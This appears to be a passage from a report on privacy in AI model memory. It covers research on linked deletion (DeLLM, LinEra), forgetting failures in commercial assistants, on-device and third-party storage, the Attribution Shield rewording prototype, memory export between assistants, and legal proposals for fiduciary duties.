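An assistant that writes summaries makes copies of what a user tells it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant saves the code in a note and writes a summary of the day, and a week later it uses the summary to update her profile. If Alice deletes her message, the code remains in the note, the summary and the profile, and perhaps in last night's backup.

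Asking the assistant to forget isn't reliable either. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was asked to forget a fact and still mentioned it in its next reply. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and then repeated it from the chat history. Ohrimenko also deleted the individual Gemini messages that mentioned Paris, but Gemini's other replies still showed where the user lived. These are single demonstrations, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

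In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether six memory systems that developers can add to a model forget when asked, using 135 requests in invented conversations. No system fully met more than two of the requests (1.5 percent). The standard was strict, since a system had to drop the fact, resist five kinds of trick question about it, and still answer questions about unrelated facts. When judged only on whether they stopped stating the fact, the systems scored from 7 to 41 percent. Often the request had changed nothing, because the software had no way to delete facts and stored "please forget my address" as another message.

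Linked deletion requires provenance, a record of where each memory came from. For each reply, Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, records which earlier messages the model could read. To delete a message, it uses these links to remove every reply the message could have influenced, directly or through another reply. It would also delete any summary the message could have influenced, but could write a new one from the remaining messages.

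Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each with ten statements about themselves. After a request to delete one fact, an ordinary assistant with memory still answered at least 96 percent of questions about it correctly. DeLLM answered 2.5 percent correctly, and it answered every question about the other facts correctly. Deleting every message that resembled the request could remove the fact just as effectively, but only with a setting so broad that the assistant answered just a quarter of the questions about facts the user wanted to keep.

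DeLLM shows the model only the five most relevant messages, which limits how far any one message can spread. This lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points on one set of conversations but raised it on a set with longer messages. DeLLM also can't link two things the user said herself. If she deletes "I live in Paris", her remark about running beside the Seine remains. The woman in the wine example would have the same problem if she had later asked whether "the new tablets" cause vivid dreams.

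Ameur and colleagues use encryption to make copies unreadable even when nobody can find them. Their system, LinEra, encrypts each message with its own key and computes each note's key from the keys of all the messages and notes the model could see while writing it. To forget a message, LinEra permanently destroys its ability to produce that message's key. It then can't compute the key to any note that depended on the message, so those notes all become unreadable at once, including the copies in backups.

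The researchers planted 71 secrets in test conversations, had the system forget them, and then attacked it with access to every file and all the remaining keys. They recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had an independent key, and none with LinEra. The guarantee doesn't cover a secret that the user repeated in another message or one already sent in an email.

LinEra also deletes notes that have nothing to do with the secret, because it treats anything the model wrote with the message in view as derived from that message. If a user forgets a share *p* of her messages at random, a note written from *f* messages survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When she forgets 1 percent, a note written from four messages has a 96 percent chance of surviving (0.99⁴), and a summary written from 100 has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). The measured losses follow this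 pattern. The scores in the table measure question answering from the stored notes.

| How the system wrote its notes | Notes lost when 1% of messages go | Score before | Score after | Score after rewriting lost notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From whole sessions and older summaries | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| From four messages at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

Rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages restored the scores but required running the model again. Ameur and colleagues advise developers to have the model read only a few messages at a time when it writes a note. OpenAI's dreaming instead learns from many conversations at once. A profile written that way may depend on thousands of messages, so any strict deletion would require the system to rewrite most of it. Separate notes are easier to read and to delete thoroughly.

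The documentation for the three main assistants doesn't describe linked deletion of this kind. Deleting data from a trained model wouldn't remove the need for linked deletion. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that giving a stored memory to models trained to forget certain facts brought back some of the answers in five of six cases.

A record of origins could also show a user that the note "User has depression" came from one question about sleep, or that a note recommending a company came from a web page and not from her. ChatGPT's Sources panel and Claude's links to past chats provide some of this after an answer, but neither gives a note's full history. The record takes little space, but it is itself sensitive, because many links to a chat about sleep suggest that the chat mattered.

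### Memory on the user's device or with a third party

The memory could also be kept outside the company that runs the assistant. Zaman and Hoque recommend that a small model on the user's phone mask health details in a message, or mark the message "Do Not Store", before it is sent. For health questions, they suggest running the whole assistant on the device so that no company receives the conversation. They haven't tested these ideas.

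Space is one limit on memory stored on a device. According to *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026), the working memory from a month of conversation can take up more room than the model itself, so the software has to compress it. In 100 test conversations, an allergy mentioned in passing survived compression at most 1 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the device kept everything. The paper recommends storing safety-critical facts in a separate record that the user can check. A short text file of notes would fit on any phone, so space is a problem for memory designed to retain whole conversations, not for all memory on a device.

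A third party could hold the notes instead. Solid, a project started by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, lets people keep their data in an online store of their choice and decide which apps may read it. An assistant that used such a store would lose access when the user withdrew permission, and she could switch assistants without moving her notes. But if the model runs in a company's data centre, the software must still send it the relevant notes with each question, and the company could keep a copy. The user would therefore control where her notes are stored, but to control how they are used she would still need the company's promise or a model of her own. The third party would also be an attractive target for thieves.

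### Attribution Shield

Dash and colleagues took a different approach in February 2026 with Attribution Shield, a prototype that tries to change what the assistant receives. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's message and the conversation so far, and writes the memory that ChatGPT might save. It learned to imitate ChatGPT from real pairs of messages and memories.
2. If the predicted memory contains something sensitive, the system warns her.
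3. It suggests a rewording that asks the same thing without tying it to her. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The predicted memories had a semantic similarity of about 60 percent to the ones ChatGPT had saved. This number measures how close two texts are in meaning, so it doesn't mean that 60 percent of the predictions were right. For example, "User takes insulin" and "User's sister takes insulin" would probably get a high similarity score. When two of the researchers compared the texts by hand, they rated about four in five predictions as very similar to the real memory.

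Dash and colleagues also report that over 94 percent of the reworded queries prevented attribution, so they no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. For each of about 36 messages, the researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether the original or the rewording attributed less to the user. It selected the rewording in 94.4 percent of cases for one version of the system and in all cases for another. A rewording could attribute less than the original and still reveal something about the user.

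The study did not test whether ChatGPT saved less after receiving the reworded messages, and there is reason to doubt that it always would. When one participant asked an impersonal question about the philosopher Schopenhauer, ChatGPT stored a note that the user was exploring his ideas. It could just as easily store "User is exploring strategies for quitting cannabis" after an impersonally worded question about quitting.

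The test is weak evidence about everyday use for other reasons too. All of the chosen messages had led to a memory, whereas about ten in eleven messages in those conversations had not. A system that predicts a memory for every message would often warn people about things ChatGPT was never going to save. Nobody has reported how users would react to these unnecessary warnings, or whether they would accept the suggested rewordings while worried about their health. The researchers judged that 87 to 91 percent of the rewordings still got a useful answer, but they chose messages that didn't rely on a long conversation. In the sleep chat, "Can antidepressants disturb sleep?" is a fine substitute for the first question, but it works less well once the user wants advice about her own dose.

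No assistant company has announced that it uses Attribution Shield. Whoever runs it also reads every message, so it would be safest on the user's own device, but the models Dash and colleagues used are too large for most phones.

### Moving a memory to another assistant

A user who dislikes how a company handles her assistant's memory can leave more easily if she can take that memory with her. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives her a prompt to paste into her old assistant to request every stored memory and anything else it has learned about her, in her own words where possible. She then pastes the answer into Claude, which turns it into separate entries that she can review. To leave Claude, she can ask it to write out its memories of her word for word.

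In the earlier model where pairs of facts bring benefits, a user who had shared 20 facts lost 39 units of benefit by leaving. A complete transfer would reduce that loss to almost nothing, so her decision to stay would be better evidence that she wants to. In practice the transfer is partial. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Ellis also found that Gemini couldn't list everything it had stored, and an old assistant with that limit can't export everything.

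The transfer also creates a second copy of an intimate profile. If, hypothetically, each company had a 2 percent chance of a serious data breach in a year, a user with a profile at both would face an almost 4 percent chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.98²). Anthropic points out that she can edit the prompt to leave out sensitive information, but its instructions don't include a reminder to delete the original. The prompt also collects everything into one block of text, which makes it easier to copy for anyone else who gets into her account.

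When memories move to a new assistant, any mistakes in them move too. The new assistant receives "User has depression" as a plain statement, without the chat that would show it was a guess. Exporting the origin of each memory along with its text would help with this. The note about Daniel's drinking could also reach a second company that he has never dealt with. Leaving out notes about other people by default would help prevent that.

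European law supports portability only in part. The GDPR gives people a right to receive and transfer data they have provided, but only where the company relies on consent or contract to process it. A company that bases memory on legitimate interests may therefore have to give the user a copy she can read, but not one in a format she can take to a competitor. European regulators have also interpreted the portability right as excluding data a company infers.

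### Duties of loyalty and care

Each of these designs covers a risk that somebody foresaw. Some legal scholars would instead place a general duty on the company. Jack Balkin, a professor at Yale Law School, argued in "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment" (2016) that companies that gather sensitive information from people who depend on them should have duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. A patient can't supervise what her doctor does with her records, so the law requires the doctor to be careful, keep her information confidential and not use it against her.

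In "A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law" (2021), Richards and Hartzog propose that a company should not process people's data or design its products in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust it. Clicking "Accept" would not release the company from this duty. A company would probably breach it if its assistant used a memory about a user's insomnia to sell her something when she was most tired.

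The comparison with doctors fits assistants better than it fitted social networks, because people confide in assistants and ask for advice. What loyalty would require in ordinary cases is less clear. The warning about alcohol helped the user's health but damaged her privacy. A duty of care might require the company to consider who else could be reading, but a court would have to decide how much consideration was enough.

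Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known criticism in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019). Company directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and Khan and Pozen doubted that a business funded by targeted advertising could also be loyal to the people it targets. They also feared that a vague duty would make dominant companies look respectable and draw attention away from reforms such as breaking them up. Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law while they pursue profit, so a statutory duty to users would come first. His reply answers the legal objection, but the practical conflict between advertising and loyalty remains for assistants that carry advertisements, and is weaker for those funded by subscriptions.

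Users may also care more about specific safeguards than about a company's character. Taheri and Carrington point out that, in the survey by Tran and colleagues, safeguards such as anonymisation affected people's judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. Safeguards and trustworthiness can support each other, since a court could treat a missing safeguard as evidence of carelessness. In 2018, US Senator Brian Schatz introduced a bill that would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online companies, but Congress did not pass it.

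### Three designs and the antidepressant

Suppose the user's assistant had one of three designs: a ban on storing health details, a separate memory for health, or linked deletion with no other limit.

| What happens | Health never stored | Separate health memory | Linked deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks about her sleep again | She has to mention the antidepressant again | The assistant already has it | The assistant already has it |
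| She asks about wine beside a colleague | No disclosure and no warning | The same, if the software treats this as dinner planning | The answer reveals the prescription |
| An agent writes to her manager about leave | The prescription stays out | It stays out, unless the software treats leave as a health matter | The email may include it |
| She wants every trace gone | She deletes the chats | She deletes the chats and the note | One request removes her message and everything written from it |

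Linked deletion does nothing until the user asks for it, and by then the colleague has read the answer. It is the worst of the three at preventing the harm, though the best at cleaning up afterward. The ban prevents the harm most reliably because it leaves no note to misjudge, but the user has to explain her situation again every time she wants help with her sleep.

A separate health memory keeps most of the benefit, but it depends on software that sorts questions correctly. Wine questions are difficult to sort because alcohol can matter to someone on medication. The assistant could add a general line about alcohol and medicines to everyone's wine advice, which would reveal nothing about the user to a colleague. If it added the line only for people with a prescription on file, the line would reveal that the user has one.

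For most users, a separate health memory combined with linked deletion seems better than any one of the three limits alone, since the separate memory restricts where a fact can appear and linked deletion removes it when they change their minds. But the ban protects Daniel if it covers other people's health, and a separate memory would at least keep his drinking out of the dinner plans. Linked deletion alone would help him only if his friend thought to delete the note.
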